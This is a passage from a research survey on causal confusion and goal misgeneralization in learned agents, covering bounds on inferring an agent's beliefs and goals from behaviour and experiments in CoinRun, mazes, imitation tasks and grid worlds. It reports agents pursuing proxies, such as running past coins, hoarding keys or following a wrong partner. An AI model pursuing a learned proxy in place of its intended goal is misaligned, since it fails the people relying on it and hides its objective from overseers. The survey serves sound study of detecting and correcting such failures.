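Bellot and colleagues' medical system, described earlier, chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to achieve a good outcome, $Y = 1$. Treatment 1 holds the patient's blood pressure, $Z$, at 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but the records contain only treatments, blood pressures and outcomes.

The table shows the two internal models, A and B, that fit the records. Each pair of outcomes lists the result of treatment 0 first, then that of treatment 1.

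| Patient type | Usual $Z$ | Usual outcomes | Model A, $do(Z{=}1)$ | Model B, $do(Z{=}1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the second drug, treatment 1 is better under both models, by 0.6 to 0.4. With it, treatment 1 is better under model A, by 0.8 to 0.2, but treatment 0 is better under model B, by 0.8 to 0.4. An observer who had watched the system choose treatment 1 for years without the second drug could not tell which treatment it would choose once the drug was introduced.

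The table also shows where the limits on the *preference gap* come from, which is how much better one treatment is than the other in the system's internal model. For types 1 and 4, $Z$ was already 1, so their outcomes can't change, and together they give treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2. The other three types make up 60% of patients and could shift the gap by up to 0.6 in either direction. The advantage of treatment 1 is therefore at least $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$, and the advantage of treatment 0 is at least $-0.2 - 0.6 = -0.8$.

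More frequent cases of $Z = 1$ would help. When $Z = 1$, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. If these success rates stayed the same, the observer could rule out treatment 0 once $Z = 1$ occurred in more than two-thirds of the records.

With a suitable causal assumption, the observer could predict the system's choice without any new records. If blood pressure and the outcome had no hidden common cause in the system's internal model, the success rates among patients with $Z = 1$ would apply to everyone under $do(Z{=}1)$, and the system would choose treatment 1. The assumption has to be true of the system's model, and being true of the world is not enough. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, that there is no confounding once another recorded variable is accounted for, also tightens the bounds.

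The bounds widen if the agent is only roughly grounded. When Bellot and colleagues let the agent's beliefs differ from the recorded probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the lower bounds fell to about $-0.55$ and $-0.88$. If the agent responds only to large differences in utility, the observer can't rule out a decision unless another beats it by a clear margin.

### Several domains and unspecified shifts

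Records from several domains can reduce the share of unknown cases. Suppose the new situation will hold both blood pressure and weight at 1. If each is 1 in half of ordinary records, independently of the other, then both are 1 in only 25% of cases, and the other 75% are unknown. In a second domain where someone has already set blood pressure to 1, only the 50% of cases where weight is not 1 are unknown. If the agent is grounded in both domains, Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 2 lets the observer use whichever domain gives the better bound for each decision.

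This works only if the observer and the agent know what the intervention will do. Theorem 3 covers an agent that learns that the mechanism behind some variables has changed, but not how it has changed. Developers might tell the medical system only that patients at a new hospital have different blood pressures. The system could interpret this in many ways, and for any pair of decisions some interpretation makes the preference gap as low as $-1$. The observer then can't rule out any decision, however extensive the training records are.

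Data from the new setting can make the system somewhat more predictable, even if they don't include outcomes. In one version of the example, the developers know that 90% of an older population has $Z = 1$, compared with 40% in training, and they tell the system this. For patients with $Z = 1$, the lower bound on treatment 1's advantage is then about $-0.55$, but the bound on treatment 0's advantage is still $-1$, so the system remains unpredictable. Bellot and colleagues note that these bounds are not the tightest possible.

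Some questions about an agent's intentions stay open even in the training domain. For example, an observer might ask whether a system believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another demographic group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can only place the believed difference in outcomes within a range of width 1, which always includes zero. If fairness means believing that this difference is zero, an observer can never show from behaviour alone that a system intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair.

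### When the agent pursues a proxy

So far the observer has known the utility and been uncertain only about the internal model. Now suppose the medical system has learned its own idea of a good outcome, $Y^*$, and maximizes that instead of $Y$. The observer can't see $Y^*$. Unless we assume something about how $Y^*$ relates to $Y$, the records place no limits on the preference gap.

Bellot and colleagues assume partial agreement. Whenever $Y = 1$, the probability that $Y^* = 1$ is at least $\alpha$, whatever the treatment and blood pressure. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the coin bets.) Among the recorded cases with $Z = 1$, treatment 1 produced a good outcome in 40% of all cases and treatment 0 in 20%. The lower bounds on the two advantages are

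$$0.4\alpha - 1 \quad \text{for treatment 1}, \qquad 0.2\alpha - 1 \quad \text{for treatment 0}.$$

| Assumption about the utility | Advantage of treatment 1 is at least | Advantage of treatment 0 is at least |
|---|---|---|
| The system maximizes $Y$ | $-0.4$ | $-0.8$ |
| Proxy with $\alpha = 0.9$ | $-0.64$ | $-0.82$ |
| Proxy with $\alpha = 0$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |

Most of the loss for treatment 1 occurs because the agreement is one-sided. Even with $\alpha = 1$, the bound for treatment 1 would be $-0.6$ instead of $-0.4$, because the assumption does not cover cases where $Y = 0$, so the system might count a treatment 0 failure as a success. Treatment 1 never failed when $Z$ was 1, so the bound for treatment 0 would return to $-0.8$.

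The bounds don't require knowing how the proxy relates to the real utility in the new situation, because they allow for the worst case. But the observer can't measure $\alpha$ and has to assume a value for it. A high value also doesn't help if the new situation never occurred in training, like a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, because the lower bound is then $-1$ even with perfect agreement.

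### The same choice from a different goal or a different belief

Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model. Their method derives the model from a policy and a goal. Each requires two of the three to find the third, but an observer who has only the agent's behaviour has only the policy.

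In the coin bets, a difference in belief can offset a difference in payoff. An agent that switches at $\alpha^* = 0.44$ may value both kinds of correct bet equally and believe that $p = 0.9$. An agent that values a correct bet on 1 twice as much as a correct bet on 0 and believes that $p = 0.6$ would switch at the same point. Repeating the experiment could not distinguish the two agents.

Likewise, if the medical system chooses treatment 0 for patients on the second drug, it may be using model B and aiming for their recovery. Or it may be using model A, with an objective that favours treatment 0 because it is cheaper. The first explanation calls for giving the system better information, and the second for changing its objective.

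This is consistent with a theorem by Leonard Savage that derives a unique utility function and a unique set of beliefs from an agent's choices. The theorem requires strict rationality and a complete ranking of all possible actions, whereas a policy shows only the action that the agent ranks highest in each situation. Richens and colleagues add that most current AI systems don't satisfy the rationality assumptions. They also point out that one can sometimes assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random, so being able to assign them doesn't show that the agent has learned anything.

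### Evidence that would separate them

One solution is to intervene on the outcome. In the coin bets, the experimenter can set $Y$ to 1 with an announced probability, so that the agent's beliefs about how $X$ affects $Y$ no longer influence its choice. An agent that values both bets equally switches at a probability of one half, and one that values a correct bet on 1 twice as much as a correct bet on 0 switches at one third. Once the observer knows the payoffs, they can infer the agent's belief from the earlier switch at $\alpha^* = 0.44$. This works only if the agent believes the announcement and the experimenter sets every variable that the agent's utility depends on.

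The developers could also give the agent the missing facts and see whether its choice changes. They could run a trial of both treatments in patients on the second drug and give the agent the results. Suppose treatment 1 works in 80% of cases and treatment 0 in 20%. An agent that wanted recovery but believed model B should switch to treatment 1, while one that wanted to save money would stay with treatment 0.

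An observer could also vary the environment and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a reward function only from optimal behaviour in several environments, and extracting a full world model requires behaviour under several goals. An observer may be able to combine the two by first extracting a world model from tasks the agent carries out as instructed, then using that model to interpret what the agent does without instructions. This would fail if the agent did not really pursue the instructed goals. Intervening on a network's internal states may also provide evidence.

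These tests are hardest to apply to simple agents like the one in CoinRun, which can't be told that the yellow disc is a coin. An observer could retrain it on levels with the coin in the middle, but if it then went to the coin, the observer would not know whether the retraining had corrected a belief or replaced a goal.

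## Experiments with agents trained on recorded behaviour

The theorems on imitation show what recordings leave undetermined, but not how often a trained network relies on the wrong input or how much intervention it takes to correct one. De Haan and colleagues tested both by giving imitators one extra input, the expert's previous action, in tasks the imitators could learn without it.

### One more input, less reward

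The tasks were MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version of each task, the previous action appeared as an extra number in the state or as a small symbol on the game screen. In the control version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens had no symbol. Both imitators had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations.

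All the imitators predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly in recordings held back from training, but their rewards differed widely. The reward of an imitator that did not see the previous action rose towards the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while an imitator that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator that saw the symbol predicted the expert's actions better than the control imitator but scored lower, so choosing between them by their error on held-out recordings would have selected the worse player.

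More demonstrations sometimes helped because the expert's previous action was only partly correlated with its current one. The expert occasionally changed its action, and at each change, predicting a repeat of the previous action would have been wrong.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce a comparison by Wang and others, who trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* from overhead images. Adding the car's past path to the input improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error on held-out data, from 0.989 to 0.834. But it also cut the distance driven from 268.95 to 144.92 and raised collisions from 3.38 to 6.49, with a wide spread.

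De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal misidentification is common in realistic settings. The evidence is less direct than the benchmark evidence because a history contains much more than past actions, and nobody masked only the past actions. Compounding errors could also have contributed, although the training data included deliberate disturbances of the kind meant to reduce them.

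### Searching for the right inputs

With $n$ inputs, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues avoid training a network for each by training one network that can imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs. At each training step they draw a random mask $G$, a list of $n$ zeros and ones, and set the inputs marked zero to zero. The network $f_\phi$ receives the masked inputs and the mask itself, and training minimizes

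$$\mathbb{E}_G\big[\ell\big(f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]),\, A\big)\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\ell$ measures the error in predicting the expert's action $A$. In confounded MountainCar, the inputs are position, velocity and previous action, so there are eight masks, and the right one is $(1,1,0)$. The recordings can't identify it, because the mask that keeps all three inputs predicts the expert at least as well.

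In *policy execution mode*, the imitator plays whole episodes under different masks and records the total reward of each. A linear regression then estimates how much each input adds to the reward, and the search tries masks with higher estimates more often. Assuming that the inputs' contributions are additive keeps the search manageable, because 30 inputs have about a billion possible masks but the regression needs only 30 weights and a constant.

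In *expert query mode*, the imitator collects states by acting under many masks and selects those where the actions differ most between masks. The expert says what it would do in these states, and the best mask is the one that best predicts the expert's answers.

Expert query mode is closer to de Haan and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the expert's responses to interventions. Policy execution finds which inputs help earn reward. Their results can differ if the expert has a bad habit, such as braking for harmless shadows. Queries would identify the shadows as a cause of braking, while policy execution would probably mask them.

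On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution kept the true causes, dropped the previous action, and restored most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. GAIL, a method that practises in the environment until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Including the previous action as an input made no significant difference to GAIL, probably because an agent that practises experiences the results of repeating its own actions.

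Expert queries also improved the imitators on these two tasks. DAgger needed far more queries to reach similar rewards, hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

Atari games pose a further problem, because single pixels are not meaningful variables. De Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally with each number representing one factor. This compression lowered the reward somewhat. On Pong and UpNDown, policy execution then matched an unconfounded imitator that used the same compression, and on Enduro it improved the result. When the researchers varied the numbers that the method had classified as nuisances in Pong, the symbol changed but the ball and paddles did not.

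Expert queries didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward. For example, an imitator could agree with the expert in nearly every frame of Pong and still miss the ball.

They also tested how much the method depends on receiving each variable as a separate input by rotating the three MountainCar inputs so that each new input combined all three. No mask can then remove the previous action without also removing some information about position and velocity.

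| Mode | Reward, separate inputs | Reward, mixed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy execution, 30 episodes | −137 | −145 |
| Expert queries, 20 queries | −140 | −165 |

### Removing a proxy known in advance

A designer who already suspects that the imitator relies on the previous action does not need the search. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that many reported cases of causal confusion are a *copycat problem*, in which the imitator repeats what the expert just did. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 100 frames and then drives for 100. Repeating the previous action is correct in 198 of the 199 frames after the first, but a car that starts at the light and follows this rule will never move.

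Wen and colleagues trained imitators on six simulated robot tasks whose observations omitted velocities and external forces. The imitators received the last two observations, which were enough to infer both the robot's speed and the expert's last action. To detect copying, they measured how well a small network could predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. In every task, the imitator was more predictable than the expert. On Hopper, the prediction error for the imitator was about an eighth of that for the expert. Some simulated cheetahs never left their starting position.

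Their remedy trains the imitator against an adversary, a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal features. The adversary also sees the expert's present action. The imitator therefore has to discard only the information about the previous action that the present one doesn't contain. If $e_t$ stands for the features, the aim is roughly

$$e_t \perp a_{t-1} \mid a_t.$$

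This has the same form as Veitch and colleagues' conditional penalty but a different justification. The previous action is not a pure nuisance, because braking a moment ago affects the car's present speed, and the expert reacts to speed. Full invariance to the previous action would therefore discard information that the imitator needs. Of Wen and colleagues' three reduced versions, the one that hid the present action from the adversary performed worst in four of the six tasks.

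The table gives average rewards on three of the tasks.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from one observation | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Cloning from two observations | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Wen and colleagues' method | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| De Haan and colleagues' method, 100 episodes | 145 | 474 | 714 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| The expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

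According to Wen and colleagues, the mask search did badly here because it could not learn to separate the factors in these larger inputs. Their own method needed no data beyond the recordings, but it required someone to name the proxy, and its gains on images were not yet significant.

Adding the second observation raised the reward of ordinary cloning in five of the six tasks, even though the imitators were copying, because knowing the speed helped more than the copying hurt. Checking only whether extra inputs lower the reward can therefore miss causal confusion. Prediction error was also misleading. On Hopper, using the adversary alone gave more than ten times the error of ordinary cloning in predicting the expert's next action, but earned a reward of 683, compared with 293 for ordinary cloning.

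### Choosing starting states or choosing examples

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their method, which randomizes only the starting state, on two simulated tasks with images. In CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, a square in the corner changed colour with the expert's last action. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, the position of a red dot showed the last two torques.

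In CartPole, the image was compressed to three numbers, and the algorithm masked only the one that captured the colour of the square. In both tasks, the masked policy did much better than ordinary cloning over five runs. It did nearly as well as a policy for which the researchers had covered the indicator by hand, although a gap remained in Reacher. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect separation of the factors, so their method shares a weakness with the mask search.

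Sometimes the recordings already contain the evidence, but training makes too little use of it. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied agents that learn from a fixed log of actions and rewards. The tasks were a grid world with traffic lights, a maze whose goal was usually in the same place, and a car-racing game with highly correlated successive actions. The logs mostly contained cases in which the proxy worked, but also rare cases in which it failed.

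The method trains several copies of the network that estimates the value of each action, and samples more often from cases on which the copies disagree. If 2% of the log consists of informative cases, a random batch of 64 contains about one. If disagreement makes each informative case ten times as likely to be sampled as any other case, they make up 17% of the samples, or about 11 per batch.

Gupta and colleagues found that causal confusion decreased as training continued, even with uniform sampling, and that active sampling reduced it with significantly fewer samples. The benefit of active sampling depended heavily on how well the disagreement measured the network's uncertainty. They suggest that causal confusion may be largely an artifact of how networks train. That is plausible for logs like these, which contain counterexamples, but it can't be the whole explanation when the correlation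 is perfect, because no sampling scheme can select a case that isn't in the log.

### Robot imitation since 2025

In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the mask search to the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a modern robot policy that predicts a sequence of movements at once. In simulation, one robot arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the other arm. Six other cubes lay on the table in every demonstration but were absent during the test.

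| Method | Success with the extra cubes | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 89% | 23% |
| ACT with the mask search | 96% | 82% |
| ACT with a random mask | not reported | 48% |
| ACT trained on varied scenes | not reported | 34% to 91% |

The varied scenes contained one to six extra cubes, and success was highest when each number was equally common. Varying the training scenes could therefore work better than the search, but it required new demonstrations, while the search required rewarded practice episodes.

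Contrary to de Haan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues argue that the inputs don't need to be separate factors. Their proof concerns whether the mapping from the true causes to the action is well defined, not whether the search will find those causes. The compressed image has 153,600 numbers, so the search can try only a tiny fraction of the masks. A random mask more than doubled the success rate, which suggests that part of the gain comes from training with masks rather than from finding the causes.

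This was also probably not causal confusion in the usual sense, because the extra cubes never moved or changed colour during training, and a constant can't correlate with the expert's actions. The policy may have used the extra cubes as landmarks for locating the red one, or removing them may have produced images unlike any in its training data. Moving the extra cubes around in the test would help distinguish these explanations.

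Records of human gaze are another source of evidence, and they provide information about the expert's reasons that the actions alone lack. *GABRIL* trains imitators to attend to the parts of the image that people looked at. Combining it with OREO, an earlier method that randomly hides whole objects during training, gave better results than OREO alone. Gaze is still imperfect evidence, since a driver may glance at the dashboard light without reacting to it.

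### Whether enough data would remove the confusion

All these experiments used small data sets by the standards of large language models. In 2022 some researchers argued that causal confusion would persist in models trained on fixed data, however much data there was.

Their argument starts from hidden causes. Suppose a model predicts what people order in cafés, and its records mention gloves but not the weather. Among people wearing gloves, 80% order soup on cold days and 20% on warm days. In a cold city, 90% of glove-wearers come in on cold days, so

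$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$$

of them order soup. In a mild city where cyclists wear gloves all year, only 30% of glove-wearers come in on cold days, and 38% order soup. A model that minimizes its average error over the combined records learns a figure in between, which is wrong for both cities. More records from the same cities do not help unless they show which city each one came from.

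The model's error becomes more serious when someone uses the model to make decisions. Gloves predict soup sales in both cities, but handing out gloves would not sell any soup. Proponents of this argument thought large models would face the same problem whenever they moved from predicting text to acting in the world. They were unsure whether fine-tuning would solve it, because further training might only replace the old correlations with those of the new setting.

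One reply is that a large model can infer much of what a single record leaves out. A long text about a café often reveals the city or the season, and a network can use these clues without labels. Such clues weaken the argument, but without them different hidden causes can fit the same text equally well, as they fit the records of the two coins.

Another reply is that a model that has to predict very diverse data should eventually represent the true causes, because they compress the data better than spurious correlations, which hold in some data and fail elsewhere. This is plausible when the data include many settings that share the same mechanisms. But compression can't distinguish between models that describe the data equally well in the same number of bits, such as the forward and reversed models of the two fair coins.

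The most persuasive reply is that text contains reports of interventions, such as drug trials, repairs and failed recipes, as well as explanations that correlation is not causation. People also learn much of what they know about causes from reading. A model could learn both that people who wear gloves are more likely to want soup and that giving people gloves does not make them want soup.

This reply shows that the original argument is ambiguous, since data can be fixed without being observational. If a researcher set a variable and wrote down the result, the record is interventional for that variable, even if a model only reads it later. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning causes from text. The model still needs some way to tell reliable reports of interventions from unreliable ones, which requires a causal assumption about the people who wrote the text.

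A model that has causal knowledge also won't necessarily act on it, and pretrained robot policies may be an example. *Vision-language-action policies* build on models trained on large collections of images and text, and *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes their visual robustness as unresolved. It cites BYOVLA, a method that reduces these policies' sensitivity to irrelevant parts of the scene by altering the images while the robot is running. But the policies also learn from robot demonstrations, so the sensitivity could come from either stage of training.

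### Learning to experiment from other agents' experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether an agent could learn how to experiment by imitating recorded experiments. They considered an expert that first intervenes on every variable to find out what affects what, then uses the results to reach a goal. They argued that an imitator that repeats these interventions in a new system collects the information it needs to reach a goal there.

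This setup avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. In their example, the expert knew how a hidden coin had landed and the imitator did not, so the same action meant something different for each. Here the expert starts with no more knowledge than the imitator and learns everything from experiments that both can perform. If the expert had known the answer and skipped the experiments, the imitator would have learned to skip them too.

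In the main test, each episode had a new causal graph on five variables, $A$ to $E$. The agent could intervene for five steps and was then told to make one variable as large as possible. It learned entirely by copying the expert's recorded actions. In training, $D$ never influenced $E$, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the test graphs, $D$ had a strong influence on $E$.

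The agent still earned nearly the highest possible reward. To check that it wasn't using a shortcut, Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with simpler rules, such as repeating the intervention that had given the highest value or choosing the variable most correlated with the target. The expert's strategy matched the agent's choices significantly better than any of these rules did. Further tests showed that the agent had to intervene in the new system, not just observe it.

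Another version had ten variables, but only five were relevant in each episode, and a cue showed which ones. The agent learned to intervene once on each relevant variable and not on the others. It did so even for combinations of variables that had never appeared together in training.

In a more complex task with images, Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations in words let passive learners generalize correctly even when the relevant features were perfectly confounded in the training data. This is consistent with the theorems, because an explanation that names the intended feature adds information that the confounded examples lack, as a sentence naming the coin would in CoinRun.

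Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, was trained only to predict text. It could still apply the strategy to new cases when its prompt included a few example experiments with explanations and reasoning.

These results show that a passively trained system can learn to discover causes. They do not show that it can learn causes from observational data, because the recordings contained many interventions and the agent could intervene again when tested. The graph experiments also made the task easier by giving the agent unlimited demonstrations from a nearly optimal expert and variables it could set directly. Internet text rarely records experiments so completely, and someone who describes an experiment often already knows how it turned out.

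Conclusions about current language models are harder to draw. Chinchilla was not fine-tuned, but developers now commonly train models further with reinforcement learning and let them use tools. If such a model designs a good experiment, its success could come from its training text, from this later practice, or from both. To find out which, researchers would need to test the same model before and after the practice, on causal systems that its training text did not describe.

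An agent's skill at experimenting does not show which objective it has learned. In the graph tasks, an instruction named the variable to maximize, so the agent only had to discover how to influence it.

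## Experiments with agents trained by reward

An agent trained by reward produces its own data by playing, whereas an imitator learns from a fixed set of recordings. Experimenters can still control which levels the agent plays, and they can move the coin in some of them to measure how much interventional evidence it needs before it stops running past the coin to the end of the level.

### How often the coin has to move

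Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, each on 100,000 generated levels. The share of training levels with a randomly placed coin varied between agents, so the training sets contained the same intervention at different frequencies. All the agents then played levels with randomly placed coins.

The researchers counted it as goal misgeneralization when an agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level, and as a capability failure when it died or got stuck. An agent that ignores coins will sometimes run into one by accident, so they also measured how often an agent would touch a coin it couldn't see.

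Agents trained without misplaced coins usually ran past one when tested. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels, or about 2,000, made this much rarer, and moving it in more levels reduced it further. (Langosco and colleagues published the rates only as a graph, and the smallest nonzero share they tried was 2%.) Even the agents trained without misplaced coins missed the coin less often than the invisible-coin baseline, so it may have attracted them slightly. Shah and colleagues found no sign of this attraction when they repeated the experiment with ten training runs. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

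Shah and colleagues also tried moving the coin a short way in many levels, rather than anywhere in a few levels. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level, even though a rule such as "run to the last fifth of the level, then look for the coin" would have earned just as much reward in training.

Moving the goal short distances during training was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained mice with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. Widening the region improved the results, but the mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large. As in CoinRun, the training levels allowed a rule that combined a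 place with an object, but the maze agents seem to have learned something closer to that rule than the CoinRun agents did.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much rarer interventions in three small grid worlds. The cheese was usually in the top left corner of a maze in the first world and on a dish in the second, and the third was a version of keys and chests. The share of distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy can lose reward, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

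Ordinary training drew levels at random from this mixture. The alternative used the adversary described earlier, which stored the levels where the agent scored furthest below the best possible score and trained it on them more often. A simple adversary could only replay levels the generator had produced, while a more advanced one could also make small edits to them. The adversaries either estimated the best possible score from the highest score so far or calculated it exactly with a program that solved the level.

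| Task | Ordinary training succeeded from about | Results with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 10% distinguishing levels | All versions succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | 1% | Succeeded at some shares where ordinary training failed |
| Keys and chests | 10% | Depended on how the adversary judged the best score |

The strongest version, which used edits and exact scores, succeeded in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. In the corner maze, it needed only one distinguishing level in 100,000, while ordinary training needed about one in ten.

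Exact scores are a large advantage, but they require a program that can solve the task, and few real tasks come with one. With estimated scores, the adversary that edited levels did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. The best possible score is then estimated as one, so an agent that opens one chest appears to have nothing left to learn there.

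The adversary mostly amplified evidence from the generator. In the main experiments, its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so it had nothing to amplify when the generator produced no distinguishing levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could do this, such as moving the cheese out of the corner, the method prevented misgeneralization even when the generator produced none. The method needed no list of suspected proxies, but someone had to choose edits that could separate the right features.

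Lost reward alone does not easily explain the difference between 2% in CoinRun and 10% in the corner maze. Running right collects more than half of all misplaced coins, and a mouse heading for a corner probably finds misplaced cheese less often. Ignoring the cheese should therefore lose more reward than ignoring the coin, so the maze should need fewer distinguishing levels. The tasks also differ in size, length of training and how easily the network learns each rule, so neither percentage can safely be applied to a new task.

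### Keys that the agent no longer needs

Langosco and colleagues intervened on their keys-and-chests maze by reversing the ratio of chests to keys. The agents made detours for surplus keys and so reached the remaining chests later, which lowered their return because later rewards counted for slightly less.

Sometimes an agent also tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying instead of opening a chest. The picture of a key in the inventory doesn't cause reward the way a key in the maze does, so chasing the picture is probably causal confusion.

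Training on both ratios can correct the preference for keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three keys and ten chests in most training levels, and ten keys and three chests in the rest. When about 10% of the levels had more keys than chests, the agent learned to stop collecting keys once it had enough.

Language-model agents can show a similar preference without any reward training on the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a goal in a grid world. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and in a layout with two paths it picked up a key on one of them 67.3% of the time. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

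### Monsters and short episodes

In Shah and colleagues' monster grid world, the agent kept collecting shields even though only apples earned reward in its training data. Each episode started with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14 × 14 grid. The agent gained 1 point for an apple and lost 1 point for colliding with a monster, unless it had a shield, in which case both the monster and the shield disappeared.

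Agents were trained on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten runs for each length. The best and worst runs at each length were discarded, and the other eight were tested on 100 episodes of 200 steps each.

| Training episodes | Behaviour in 200-step episodes |
|---|---|
| 25 steps | More shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps |
| 100 steps | Almost identical to agents trained on 200 steps |
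| 200 steps | Once the monsters were gone, picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random |

Shah and colleagues plotted the collection rates but did not state them as numbers. The graphs show that the behaviour of the agents trained on short episodes fell between the intended behaviour and preferring shields in all circumstances.

Lengthening the episodes left the reward rule unchanged but gave the agents practice in a situation they had rarely met, with no monsters left. An agent that always favours shields loses very little while monsters are around. By step 100, trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters, and the same preference then makes them collect fewer apples.

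### When the agent changes its own situation

Shah and colleagues' tree world had no separate test levels. An agent earned 1 point for each tree it cut down, and the trees grew back faster when more were standing. By their formula, the chance of a new tree appearing at each step was about 24% when six of the ten trees were left, 9% when one was left, and one in a million when none were.

The untrained agent rarely cut anything down, so there were usually ten trees and cutting faster always increased its reward. As it improved, it felled every tree and then received almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone until at least seven were standing, and its reward recovered. In other runs, where trees could not regrow once all were gone, the agent cut them all down and its reward never recovered.

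The agent thus caused the informative situation itself, once it was competent enough to do so. Greater skill can also have the opposite effect, when an agent becomes so skilful that it stops making revealing mistakes. Learning by causing such situations is also damaging, and it works only if the damage is reversible.

Shah and colleagues also tested an agent that other researchers had built to learn from a partner. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, and any partner present during training knew the order. Shah and colleagues then gave it a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this partner, lost points repeatedly and did far worse than an agent acting at random.

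The agent could see its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following a partner that was wrong. But no partner in training had ever been wrong, and following one had always been a good strategy. The agent's creators suggested training it with a wider range of partners, which would amount to intervening on whether the partner knows the order.

### Inferring the reward in new levels

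The experiments so far gave agents more informative levels together with the true reward. Armstrong and colleagues instead tested ACE, which saw levels with misplaced coins but received no reward on them. ACE inferred one candidate reward for the coin and another for the right-hand end.

| Agent | Share of levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy that only moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
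| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent did only 3.63 percentage points better than the simple policy, and Armstrong and colleagues think it may just have been better at avoiding monsters and holes. In one test level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind the agent. ACE turned back for the coin in the same situation.

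Some of ACE's gain over the ordinary agent may come from practice rather than from inferring the reward, because ACE practised for 100,000 steps in the new levels and the ordinary agent did not. The 6.28-point difference between the two versions of ACE is better evidence for the value of the person's choice, assuming both had similar practice. Armstrong and colleagues did not report how well an agent trained on the true reward in these levels would have done, so it is unclear how many of the remaining coins were hard to reach. They were also testing their own company's product.

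In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo instead of a person to supervise a simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese near the upper right corner of mazes. Given descriptions of the mazes and the mouse's paths, the model identified in 80% of queries that the mouse might be learning to reach that location instead of the cheese.

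The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the paths in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to continue training the mouse in the original mazes. GPT-4 Turbo could tell whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of cases but solved only 10% of the mazes itself.

The new reward made the mouse better at finding cheese elsewhere when the original region had a size of 2 to 7 or 9, with the largest gain at 4. It made no difference at size 1. The reward model had learned to penalize going to the corner when the cheese was somewhere else, but in those training mazes the cheese was always in the corner.

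### Mixed goals and earlier training

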